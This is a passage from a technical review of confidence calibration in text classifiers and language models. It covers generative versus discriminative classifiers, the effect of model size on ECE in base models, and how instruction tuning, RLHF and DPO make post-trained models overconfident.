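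| Diffusion | The original text, from versions with more and more tokens masked | It fills in a masked label |

Kasa and colleagues call the masked and label-last models pseudo-generative because neither explicitly models the probability of a text given its label. The label-last model has a practical advantage over the label-first one because it needs to process a text only once, however many labels there are.

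The nine datasets were four sets of film reviews (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes, SST-2 and SST-5), news articles sorted by topic, tweets sorted by emotion, tweets about finance, posts that might contain hate speech, and a general sentiment collection. Each had two to six labels. The models had 1, 6 or 12 layers, and the largest had between 110 million and 160 million parameters. Each model trained on 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 examples, or on the full dataset. With three repetitions of each configuration, there were 9 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 2,835 training runs.

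The results only partly matched the pattern Ng and Jordan found. Among 12-layer models, the label-first and diffusion models classified better than the encoder when data was scarce, and their lead shrank as data increased. With plenty of data, the masked model classified best. Among 1-layer models, only the encoder kept improving with more data.

### Calibration of the five models

Kasa and colleagues discuss calibration in most detail for SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. The 12-layer encoder was well calibrated at every training size, from 128 examples to the full 8,544. The masked model was as well calibrated only when trained on a lot of data. When data was scarce, the 12-layer label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last model on seven of the nine datasets. They left the diffusion model out of the calibration comparison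 because its masking process produced only yes-or-no outputs. A different kind of noise would have given probabilities, but it made the model classify slightly worse.

The encoder's result with very little data may partly reflect the base-rate trap. A classifier could ignore the text and always choose "positive", the most common grade in the SST-5 training data, with that grade's share of the data (27.2%) as its confidence. It would be right on 25.3% of the test reviews, for an ECE of 0.019. The paper's results don't rule this out, because they include only ECE and the maximum calibration error (the largest gap in any bin). This is much less of a concern with the full dataset, because the encoder had by then learned to tell the grades apart.

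The label-first model's advantage over the label-last one may come from accuracy alone, because it was generally more accurate with little data.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) partly tests whether the encoder's calibration stays steady as the training data grows. The ECE of a fine-tuned encoder showed no consistent trend. It was highest with 10% of the data, at 0.096, and lowest with 20%, at 0.041, but these differences were about as large as those between repeated runs. The encoder was overconfident throughout, with mean confidence 4.8 points above accuracy with 5% of the data and 6.6 points above with all of it, even though the training procedure fitted new temperatures each time. A simpler classifier based on short word sequences did worse, with an ECE of 0.123 on the smallest training set and 0.159 on the full one.

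In the conference version of their paper, Kasa and colleagues plausibly attribute the encoder's good calibration to its log loss, which applies only to the label. The label-first model also minimises log loss, but over every token of the text, and its label probability comes from comparing the probabilities of whole texts. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to estimate whether a claim is true, and shows how errors shared by both sides can cancel out.

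Errors that differ between labels don't cancel. The average IMDb review in the training data has 314 tokens. If a model overstated the evidence for one label by 2% per token, the odds for the whole review would be off by a factor of 1.02³¹⁴, or about 500. In practice some errors would favor the other label, but a long text can still produce the same kind of overconfidence as in naive Bayes.

### The effect of size, and the claim that both kinds are poorly calibrated

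As the models grew from 1 to 12 layers, ECE stayed level or rose. Kasa and colleagues plot this result without a table of values, and compare it to what Guo and colleagues found for deeper ResNets. Classification generally improved with size when the models were trained on all the data, so either confidence rose at least as fast as accuracy, or the classifiers were underconfident. Kasa and colleagues do not report the mean confidence needed to tell which happened.

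Papers on calibration often describe both discriminative and generative classifiers as unreliable. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) describes BERT-style classifiers as poorly calibrated and often overconfident. It cites Desai and Durrett among others, although they found little miscalibration on text similar to the models' training data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that such encoders are well calibrated. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes current generative language models as prone to overconfidence when they classify text from a few examples in the prompt. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 evaluation by Liang and colleagues, in which prompted models were almost always overconfident on classification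 tasks.

Kasa and colleagues' results contradict the claim that both kinds of classifier are poorly calibrated in general. Their encoder was well calibrated on SST-5 at every training size, and so was the masked model once it had enough data. The results on prompted models may well be right, but those models were not trained on the labels, so their training did not match their label probabilities to how often each label was correct.

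The contradictory evidence is also limited, because the largest models in the study were small by current standards and started from random weights. Developers rarely train a text classifier from random weights when a pretrained model is available.

### Comparisons between pretrained models

For the conference version, Kasa and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained 12-layer versions of BERT (as an encoder) and GPT-2 (as a label-first model). Pretraining removed the generative model's advantage on small training sets, and BERT classified better at every training size on most datasets. This comparison did not cover calibration.

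A follow-up by Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), *Generative vs Discriminative?*, tested BERT and GPT-2 classifiers on texts with misleading cues, such as mentions of demographic groups in online comments. When such cues were easy to pick up, the purely generative classifiers had competitive average accuracy but much lower accuracy on their worst group. The study has no calibration results, but unless a classifier's confidence also drops for that group, it will be overconfident there, and an ECE computed over all texts may not show it.

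In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), encoders were better calibrated than large language models when estimating the probability that a radiology report contained an inconsistency. The study measured calibration without any rescaling. BERT models with six or more layers had an ECE between 0.027 and 0.033, compared with 0.165 for a 4-layer BERT. The probabilities from two families of large language models, Gemma and Llama, differed greatly from the actual frequencies.

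The study also found that only 39% of the 4-layer model's predictions fell in the probability bins closest to 0 and 1, compared with 80% to 98% for every other model. The deeper BERT models were therefore more confident than the 4-layer model, and they were also better calibrated. This improvement was in the confidence values themselves and could not have come from higher accuracy alone. Gemma and Llama were about as confident as the deeper BERT models, but their confidence was much less justified.

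*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a question-answering experiment that produced the opposite ranking. GPT-3, an early large language model, answered in its own words, and its confidence was better calibrated than that of a BERT model trained on labelled data. This held whether confidence was measured by length-adjusted sequence probability or by agreement among several sampled answers.

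The two kinds of model can differ only slightly in calibration after rescaling. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned encoders with two sizes of Qwen3.5, a generative language model whose confidence came from its scores for the possible labels. The study repeatedly split the texts in half, and the ranges below cover the middle 95% of the resulting values, which were apparently measured after recalibration.

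| Model | ECE |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 0.056–0.060 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.040–0.046 |
| Encoders, familiar kinds of text | 0.046–0.058 |
| Encoders, unfamiliar kinds of text | 0.057–0.065 |

The larger Qwen model had a lower ECE than the smaller one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. On familiar text, the encoders' ECEs were roughly between those of the two Qwen models.

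Diffusion models can now also provide label probabilities, though not yet good ones. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) takes scores from LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, without training it on the task. Before any adjustment, the ECE was typically between 0.4 and 0.7.

For generative classifiers, the ranking can depend on how the researcher computes confidence. A label such as "not relevant" consists of several tokens, and the researcher can add up their log-probabilities, which gives the log-probability of the whole label, or average them. Suppose two labels of four tokens each have total log-probabilities of −2 and −6. The first label gets a probability of 0.98 with the totals and 0.73 with the averages (−0.5 and −1.5). When all labels have the same number of tokens, averaging is the same as temperature scaling with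 that number as the temperature.

*When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compares BioMistral, a language model adapted to biomedical text, with an instruction-tuned model on a biomedical classification task. Which model had the lower ECE depended on whether labels were scored by totals or averages. With totals, BioMistral's ECE was between 0.063 and 0.117, and the instruction-tuned model's was between 0.196 and 0.270. With averages, the instruction-tuned model had the lower ECE in all six matched comparisons. Switching from totals to averages barely changed either model's accuracy. An encoder's output layer gives each label a single score, so encoders don't require this choice.

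## Base language models answering questions: confidence and model size

The belief that larger models are better calibrated comes largely from experiments on question answering. Most of the early experiments used base models, which are trained only to predict text. A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researcher has to decide which tokens make up the answer and how to turn their probabilities into a confidence score.

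### From token probabilities to confidence in an answer

The simplest format is a multiple-choice question with lettered options. The prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. If A, B, C and D get 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, their total is 0.80, and dividing by that total gives A a confidence of 0.50. The researcher scores only the letter, which is a single token, so longer options are not penalized for their length.

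The researcher can also score the options as words, by computing the sequence probability of each candidate answer and dividing it by the sum over all candidates. The result then depends on how each answer is worded. One question in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) is about a character who has practised for months for a driving exam. The correct answer, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94.

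When a model answers in its own words, there is no fixed list of candidate answers over which to normalize its probabilities. Some researchers instead use the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. Others sample many answers to the same question, group those that mean the same, and use the share of answers in the largest group.

The true/false format works for an answer of any length, whether or not the model wrote it. The two options are usually lettered, and the probability the model assigns to "(A) True" is its confidence in the answer.

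### T5 and UnifiedQA at 3 and 11 billion parameters

Jiang and colleagues scored candidate answers with several models, including T5, which was trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. UnifiedQA is not strictly a base model. One test set mixed questions about science, stories and reading passages, and the other was MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects.

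| Model | Mixed questions: accuracy, ECE | MMLU: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion | 31.3%, 0.231 | 26.8%, 0.248 |
| T5, 11 billion | 35.9%, 0.206 | 27.4%, 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | 76.9%, 0.095 | 43.7%, 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 81.6%, 0.067 | 47.9%, 0.175 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that these models were poorly calibrated, with most confidence values close to 0 or 1. But the larger version had a lower ECE in every comparison, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues had found when they compared LeNet with ResNet. Jiang and colleagues attributed the difference to data. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 is limited by its small dataset, but there is so much pretraining text that a larger language model can use its extra capacity to learn more facts and model the text better. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' account of overconfidence, because a language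 model doesn't come close to fitting that much text completely.

The larger models were also more accurate, and that alone lowers ECE. Jiang and colleagues computed ECE over all candidate answers, including those the model didn't choose. Take a model that always gives one of four options a confidence of 1 and the rest 0, and is right with frequency a. Its chosen answers have a gap of 1 − a and a quarter of the weight. The other answers are correct with frequency (1 − a)/3 and have three quarters of the weight. So

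ECE = (1 − a)/4 + (1 − a)/4 = (1 − a)/2

By this formula, UnifiedQA's rise in accuracy on the mixed questions would lower the ECE by 0.024, and it actually fell by 0.028. On MMLU, the formula gives a drop of 0.021, but the ECE fell by 0.047. Accuracy could therefore explain nearly all of the improvement on the mixed questions but less than half of it on MMLU. These shares are rough because UnifiedQA was not quite as extreme as this imaginary model. The formula fits BART, a 400-million-parameter model, almost exactly. After the same question-answering training, BART answered 66.2% of the mixed questions correctly, which implies an ECE of 0.169 under total certainty. Its actual ECE was 0.166.

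### Four sizes of base model, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters

The most influential evidence for the effect of size comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). It tested Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens of text.

The models answered all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests by many contributors. With lettered options, the ECE of the chosen answers fell as model size increased in almost all cases. It also fell when the prompt included five solved examples. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's own format, where the model writes out the chosen option in full. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, and on LogiQA, a set of logic problems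 that were difficult for them.

Accuracy also rose with size, so better calibration in larger models does not by itself show that their confidence values improved. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. This is weak evidence, because it compares easy tasks with hard ones, and a model may have lower confidence on a hard task. Their calibration curves are stronger evidence, because for the largest models, options with a higher probability were correct correspondingly more often over the whole range of probabilities. A model with the same high confidence in every answer could not produce such a curve, however accurate it was.

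The result depended on the question format, though. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and the models' probabilities for that option were badly calibrated. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and including 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help. They point out that a model only needs to compare ordinary options with each other, while "none of the above" requires it to assess each option by itself.

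This can't be the whole explanation, because the true/false format requires the same kind of assessment and worked well. In that format, they paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a random wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1, and ECE again fell as model size increased. The phrase "none of the above" may have been part of the problem.

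### Self-evaluation, and a false success on code

Kadavath and colleagues then had the models assess their own answers, which was harder. Without examples in the prompt, the true/false probability was usually near 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than ranking ability. Self-evaluation almost always improved with model size. Answers with a true/false probability above 0.5 were more accurate than answers in general, and the difference was greater for larger models.

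One of the five tasks was HumanEval, a set of short Python problems in which a program counts as correct if it passes the tests. The smaller models appeared well calibrated only because they gave nearly all their programs a probability close to zero, and nearly all were wrong. Kadavath and colleagues warn that Brier scores are misleading for the same reason. A small model that solves 2% of the problems and always has a confidence of 0.02 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.02, but these scores are low only because of the base-rate trap. A larger model that solves 30% of the problems and has a Brier score of 0.15 would look much worse, but its skill score would be 0.29, compared with zero for the small one. On a task this hard for small models, ECE and Brier score can both rise with size while the forecasts become more useful.

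A confidence signal that worked for trivia also failed on code. When a model's sampled answers to a trivia question varied little, the model was more likely to be correct. On HumanEval, as models grew, this signal became worse at ranking problems they would solve above those they wouldn't. Larger models solved harder problems and wrote many different correct programs for each, so variety was no longer a sign of error.

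Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the predictions were well calibrated on other trivia questions, especially for the larger models. The 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia, but only 0.69 on a set of Python functions from GitHub. Adding Python functions and two other tasks to the training data raised the Python score to 0.88. On unfamiliar tasks, larger models tended to be better at distinguishing questions they would answer correctly from those they would not, but calibration was often poor, mostly because the models were underconfident.

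### Pythia: lower ECE at the same accuracy

An experiment in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates the effects of accuracy and confidence more cleanly than any of these. It used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order.

On MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt, every Pythia model was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, but ECE fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest. Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement had to come from the confidence values, which Zhu and colleagues found moved into a lower and narrower range as the models grew.

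They suggest that the larger models were more aware of their own limits, but a simpler explanation is that the larger models could have just stopped favouring one answer letter over the others. A model that guesses among four letters is right about 25% of the time, so it is calibrated if its confidence is always about 0.25. This would be a real improvement in calibration, but the model's confidence still wouldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones (the base-rate trap).

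The effect of size was different on two other tasks. When the models predicted the next token of ordinary text, the task they had trained on, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. When they predicted the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia text, which takes factual knowledge, larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated.

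Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through its training. Its ECE on ordinary text dropped early and stayed low while accuracy continued to rise. On MMLU, more training lowered ECE with little gain in accuracy, except for a rise at the very end. ECE fell consistently with size in the Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5 families, but not in the original LLaMA models.

### Short answers, long answers and GPT2-XL

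The experiments so far mostly used answers of a single token or a few words. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, tested models on eight tasks with answers ranging from a phrase to a paragraph. They measured each model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which adjusts the sequence probability for length. They used GPT-4 to check phrase and sentence answers against reference answers. For most of the paragraph tasks, they used another model to split the text into separate claims, each with its own confidence, and then used GPT-4 to check the claims against Wikipedia.

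They concluded that larger models in the same family are better calibrated on short answers but not necessarily on long ones. The table shows their ECE values averaged separately over the short-answer and long-answer tasks.

| Model | Phrases | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | 0.056 | 0.052 | – |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.136 | 0.114 | 0.167 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.181 |
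| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.179 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.168 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.162 |

The evidence for a difference between short and long answers is weak. It comes from the LLaMA family, whereas the larger Llama 2 model had a slightly lower average ECE at every length. Liu and colleagues also ran the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA at reduced numerical precision to fit it on one graphics processor, which may have altered its probabilities. Results on individual tasks also differ from the averages. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA had the highest ECE of the three on Natural Questions (0.169), which has short answers, and the lowest on biographies (0.105), which are a paragraph long.

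The meaning of the confidence measure also changes with the length of the answer. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, of which nine are easy to predict, with a probability of 0.95 each, and one is a date with a probability of 0.2. Whether the sentence is true depends only on the date, but the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.81. If a larger model gives the nine easy tokens a probability of 0.99 each, the mean rises to 0.84 even though the probability of the date is still 0.2. This problem hardly arises for answers of one or two tokens.

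GPT2-XL, the smallest model, had a much lower ECE than any LLaMA model on phrases and sentences. Liu and colleagues call it better calibrated, which is correct by the definition of calibration, and observe that it was rarely overconfident in wrong answers. But it was also seldom right. On Natural Questions, only 6.2% of the more confident half of its answers were correct. Unless its confidence ranked answers worse than chance, its overall accuracy was no higher than 6.2%, and a constant confidence equal to that accuracy would have given a Brier score of at most 0.058. GPT2-XL's Brier score was 0.055, so its skill score was at most about 0.05. Its low ECE resembles that of the small models on HumanEval.

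### The same claims with two kinds of confidence

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares agreement among samples with the model's own rating from 0 to 10 as measures of confidence in the same long answers. All its models were post-trained, so it is only indirect evidence about base models. GPT-4o split each answer into single factual claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. Each cell gives the smaller model's ECE first, then the larger model's.

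| Models | Biographies: agreement | Biographies: own rating | LongFact: agreement | LongFact: own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | 0.100, 0.100 | 0.268, 0.106 | 0.085, 0.083 | 0.035, 0.042 |
| Mistral, 7 billion and 8x7 billion | 0.137, 0.123 | 0.445, 0.153 | 0.084, 0.078 | 0.100, 0.053 |
| Qwen2, 7 and 72 billion | 0.109, 0.112 | 0.415, 0.114 | 0.063, 0.076 | 0.035, 0.061 |

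On biographies, model size greatly affected the calibration of the models' own ratings but barely affected that of agreement among samples. LongFact, which has questions on 38 topics, is a partial exception, because the ratings of two of the three small models already had a low ECE and those of their larger versions had a slightly higher ECE.

The paper suggests that larger models are better at assessing claims, but the AUROC of the ratings on biographies rose only modestly, from 0.71 to 0.73 for Llama 3 and from 0.64 to 0.72 for Qwen2. Most of the fall in ECE must therefore have another cause, and higher accuracy is a likely one. When Shen asked small models to state their confidence, the median stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose towards that level. If the ratings of biographies behaved the same way, agreement among samples was the better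 measure all along, because its ECE was already low in the small models and did not depend on a rise in accuracy.

### Newer base models, with answers grouped by meaning

The largest recent experiment found that size had no significant effect on the calibration of base models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used questions from two mathematics datasets and two trivia datasets, with five solved examples in each prompt. They sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They took the most common answer as the model's answer and its share of the 50 samples as the confidence. For example, if 35 samples mean "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.70.

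Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Larger models were more accurate, but accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated. Confidence in the most common answer therefore rose with accuracy, unlike the stated confidence in Shen's experiment.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether length matters by asking for answers in a word or phrase and, separately, in a full sentence. Base models were well calibrated with both. Grouping answers by meaning removes the influence of easily predicted words, so this result supports the suspicion that the geometric mean caused the calibration problems with sentences in Liu and colleagues' results. However, the two experiments used different models and questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues did not test paragraphs.

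They explain the result through log loss. Suppose that, on some group of questions, a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, across all its wordings, but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of all those wordings would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They then assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds all such improvements that are easy for the model to learn. An improvement is easy to learn if the model can predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer.

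This condition fails when a model solves a problem in writing before it answers, since the outcome is hard to predict before the working is done. As expected, base models that wrote out their reasoning were poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems, and they were underconfident. On easy problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-on networks to predict the answers of five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The more closely an add-on could match a model's distribution of answers, the better calibrated that model was.

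*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) also shows no sign of a size effect on calibration with lettered options, though it is a less direct test. The study measured 15 base models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters and the post-trained version of each. Accuracy rose with size, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71. On a set of about 420 general-knowledge questions, every model had an ECE of roughly 0.1 or less by at least one measure of confidence, which is a lenient standard because there were more than a dozen measures. The three models that stood out as poorly calibrated were all post-trained, and post-training generally made calibration on lettered options worse.

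Format therefore seems to matter more than length. Size made little difference when the task resembled a base model's training, such as continuing ordinary text or answering directly in its own words. Size helped most clearly with lettered options and true/false questions, where a small model may not yet have learned how the letters relate to the answers. This would also explain why solved examples in the prompt, which demonstrate the format, improved calibration in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments. Five such examples were not enough for the small Pythia models on MMLU, which were overconfident in their letter answers even though their probabilities for ordinary text were well calibrated.

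## Post-trained models: whether confidence changes with size or only accuracy

Most people only use models that have gone through post-training, such as those behind chat assistants. The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of March 2023. It includes calibration plots for the base and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU questions, with the probability of each answer letter as confidence. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model.

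The second figure is worse than it looks because the plots cover all four letters, including those the model didn't choose. As in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a model that is always completely certain therefore has an ECE of only half its error rate. At an accuracy of 85%, that is 0.075, so an ECE of 0.074 would be close to the worst case. But OpenAI compared a single model of undisclosed size before and after several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show which kind worsened calibration or whether size matters.

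### Instruction tuning and RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, which still minimises log loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People rank responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that get a high reward.

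Zhu and colleagues measured the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA after each step. For fine-tuning, they took equal-sized samples from Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca has 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 starting tasks, and OpenAssistant has conversations that volunteers wrote. They trained for three passes through the data, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones.

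Fine-tuning all the weights on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. Fine-tuning them on OpenAssistant harmed it less, and on MMLU it lowered ECE during the first epoch, perhaps because the model got better at following instructions. ECE rose quickly in later epochs. With LoRA, ECE often rose by only about 0.001 as training continued. Accuracy stayed broadly stable, so most of the change in ECE must have come from confidence.

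Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca harmed calibration more because its responses are less varied. The pattern also resembles the overfitting that Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers, since a large model was trained for several epochs on a small dataset.

RLHF caused no significant further rise in ECE, even after three passes. This is only weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration, because the experiment started with the model fine-tuned on Alpaca, which was already poorly calibrated, and used LoRA, which limits how much a model can change. RLHF might have raised ECE more in a well-calibrated model.

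### Why a reward for right answers encourages overconfidence

Suppose a model's favoured answer to a certain kind of question is right 60% of the time, and the only alternative is right the other 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.6. Now suppose the model instead earns a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If it gives the favoured answer with probability q, its expected reward is

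0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is 0.52 at the calibrated value of q = 0.6 and 0.60 at q = 1, so the best policy is complete certainty. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, attribute this to the reward applying to a single response, whereas log loss applies to the probabilities themselves.

In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best odds for the favoured answer are then

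new odds = old odds × exp(d / β)

where d is the difference in expected reward between the two answers, here 0.2. Starting from a calibrated 0.6, or odds of 1.5, the model ends up at 0.65 if β is 1 and at 0.92 if β is 0.1. The penalty limits the overconfidence but doesn't remove it, and the final confidence depends on a training setting that has nothing to do with how often the answer is right.

Benchmark scoring rules add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues (2025), who observe that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, more than admitting uncertainty does. The paper also cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

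Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to be certain, even though it uses log loss. Wagner and Abend point out that the training responses may be predictions. If the people who wrote them always gave the answer they thought most likely, a calibrated model of those responses would give that answer a probability of 1, even if such answers were right only 60% of the time.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause overconfidence, though, because its effect on calibration depends on the reward. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) replaces the usual reward with one based on the model's own token-level confidence. This improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

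### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning compared

Nakkiran and colleagues expected models to stay calibrated when trained with log loss, but saw no reason to expect this after other kinds of training. For both base and post-trained models, they drew 50 samples and measured confidence in an answer as its share of those samples. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated and typically overconfident. When these models wrote out their reasoning, however, they were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on a harder mathematics dataset.

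The most informative comparison is between three training stages of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. Calibration was significantly worse after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) shows that further training can reverse the damage to calibration. It starts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose post-training ended with reinforcement learning, and compares further training by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. All three use the same data from seven benchmarks, including examples in which the model evaluates answers. Supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning also brought confidence and accuracy closer together, but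 only by raising accuracy, and the model's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones by confidence hardly changed.

These findings seem to contradict those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration and RLHF didn't. But log loss favours calibrated probabilities only for the kind of text in the training data, and only while the model isn't overfitting. Zhu and colleagues trained repeatedly on general instructions and then tested other tasks, whereas *Know When You're Wrong* trained and tested on the same kinds of task. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore preserve or restore calibration, but doesn't guarantee it.

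Because base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, they can also help calibrate them. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does this for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

### Accuracy limits how large the error can be

Nakkiran and colleagues also looked for an effect of scale among post-trained models, using accuracy as a substitute for scale because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed 1 minus its accuracy, which is the error of a model that is certain of every answer. Among the overconfident models, they found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond the effect of this limit. Among the underconfident ones, the error tended to fall only as accuracy approached 100%, and they doubt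 this pattern is reliable. Neither result suggests that more capable post-trained models have better confidence values.

The limit is especially important for frontier models because their accuracy has changed quickly. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from January 2025. Within a year, frontier models' accuracy on it rose from below 10% to over 60%. If confidence stayed at 0.95, a rise in accuracy from 10% to 60% would by itself lower ECE from 0.85 to 0.35.

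### Stated confidence in eleven models

Shen tested whether this happens in practice by asking eleven post-trained models for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE before any rescaling.

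| Model | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 33.7%, 0.497 | 22.4%, 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.5%, 0.210 | 42.9%, 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 75.0%, 0.229 | 59.0%, 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 87.9%, 0.043 | 69.2%, 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.8%, 0.023 | 78.5%, 0.129 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.4%, 0.546 | 24.8%, 0.539 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 63.5%, 0.240 | 41.6%, 0.425 |
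| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.8%, 0.164 | 50.7%, 0.401 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 25.5%, 0.687 | 23.7%, 0.675 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 72.6%, 0.224 | 41.2%, 0.541 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.2%, 0.068 | 67.1%, 0.262 |

Accuracy rose with size in every model family, but median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00, so Shen attributes the fall in expected calibration error (ECE) to higher accuracy alone.

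The table supports this. Accuracy plus ECE is an upper bound on mean confidence, and equals it if a model is overconfident in every bin. Across all 22 combinations of model and test, the sums range from 79% to 98%, while accuracy ranges from 22% to 92%. In the Llama family, the sums increase with size, from 81% to 92% on ARC and from 79% to 91% on TruthfulQA, so the larger models were, if anything, more confident. The one exception to the fall in ECE is on ARC, between the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points but ECE also rose slightly, presumably because confidence rose even more.

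Stated confidence also hardly changed with the difficulty of the test. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy plus ECE was about 95% on both tests, although the model answered 73% of the questions correctly on one and 41% on the other.

As a result, the same model needed very different corrections on different benchmarks. The best temperature for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.97 on ARC, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the temperatures were 3.24 and 57.8, which would turn a stated confidence of 0.95 into 0.71 on ARC and 0.51 on TruthfulQA. In eight of the 22 combinations, all with accuracy below 50%, the fitted temperature reached the maximum of 100 that Shen allowed and still didn't fully correct the model's confidence.

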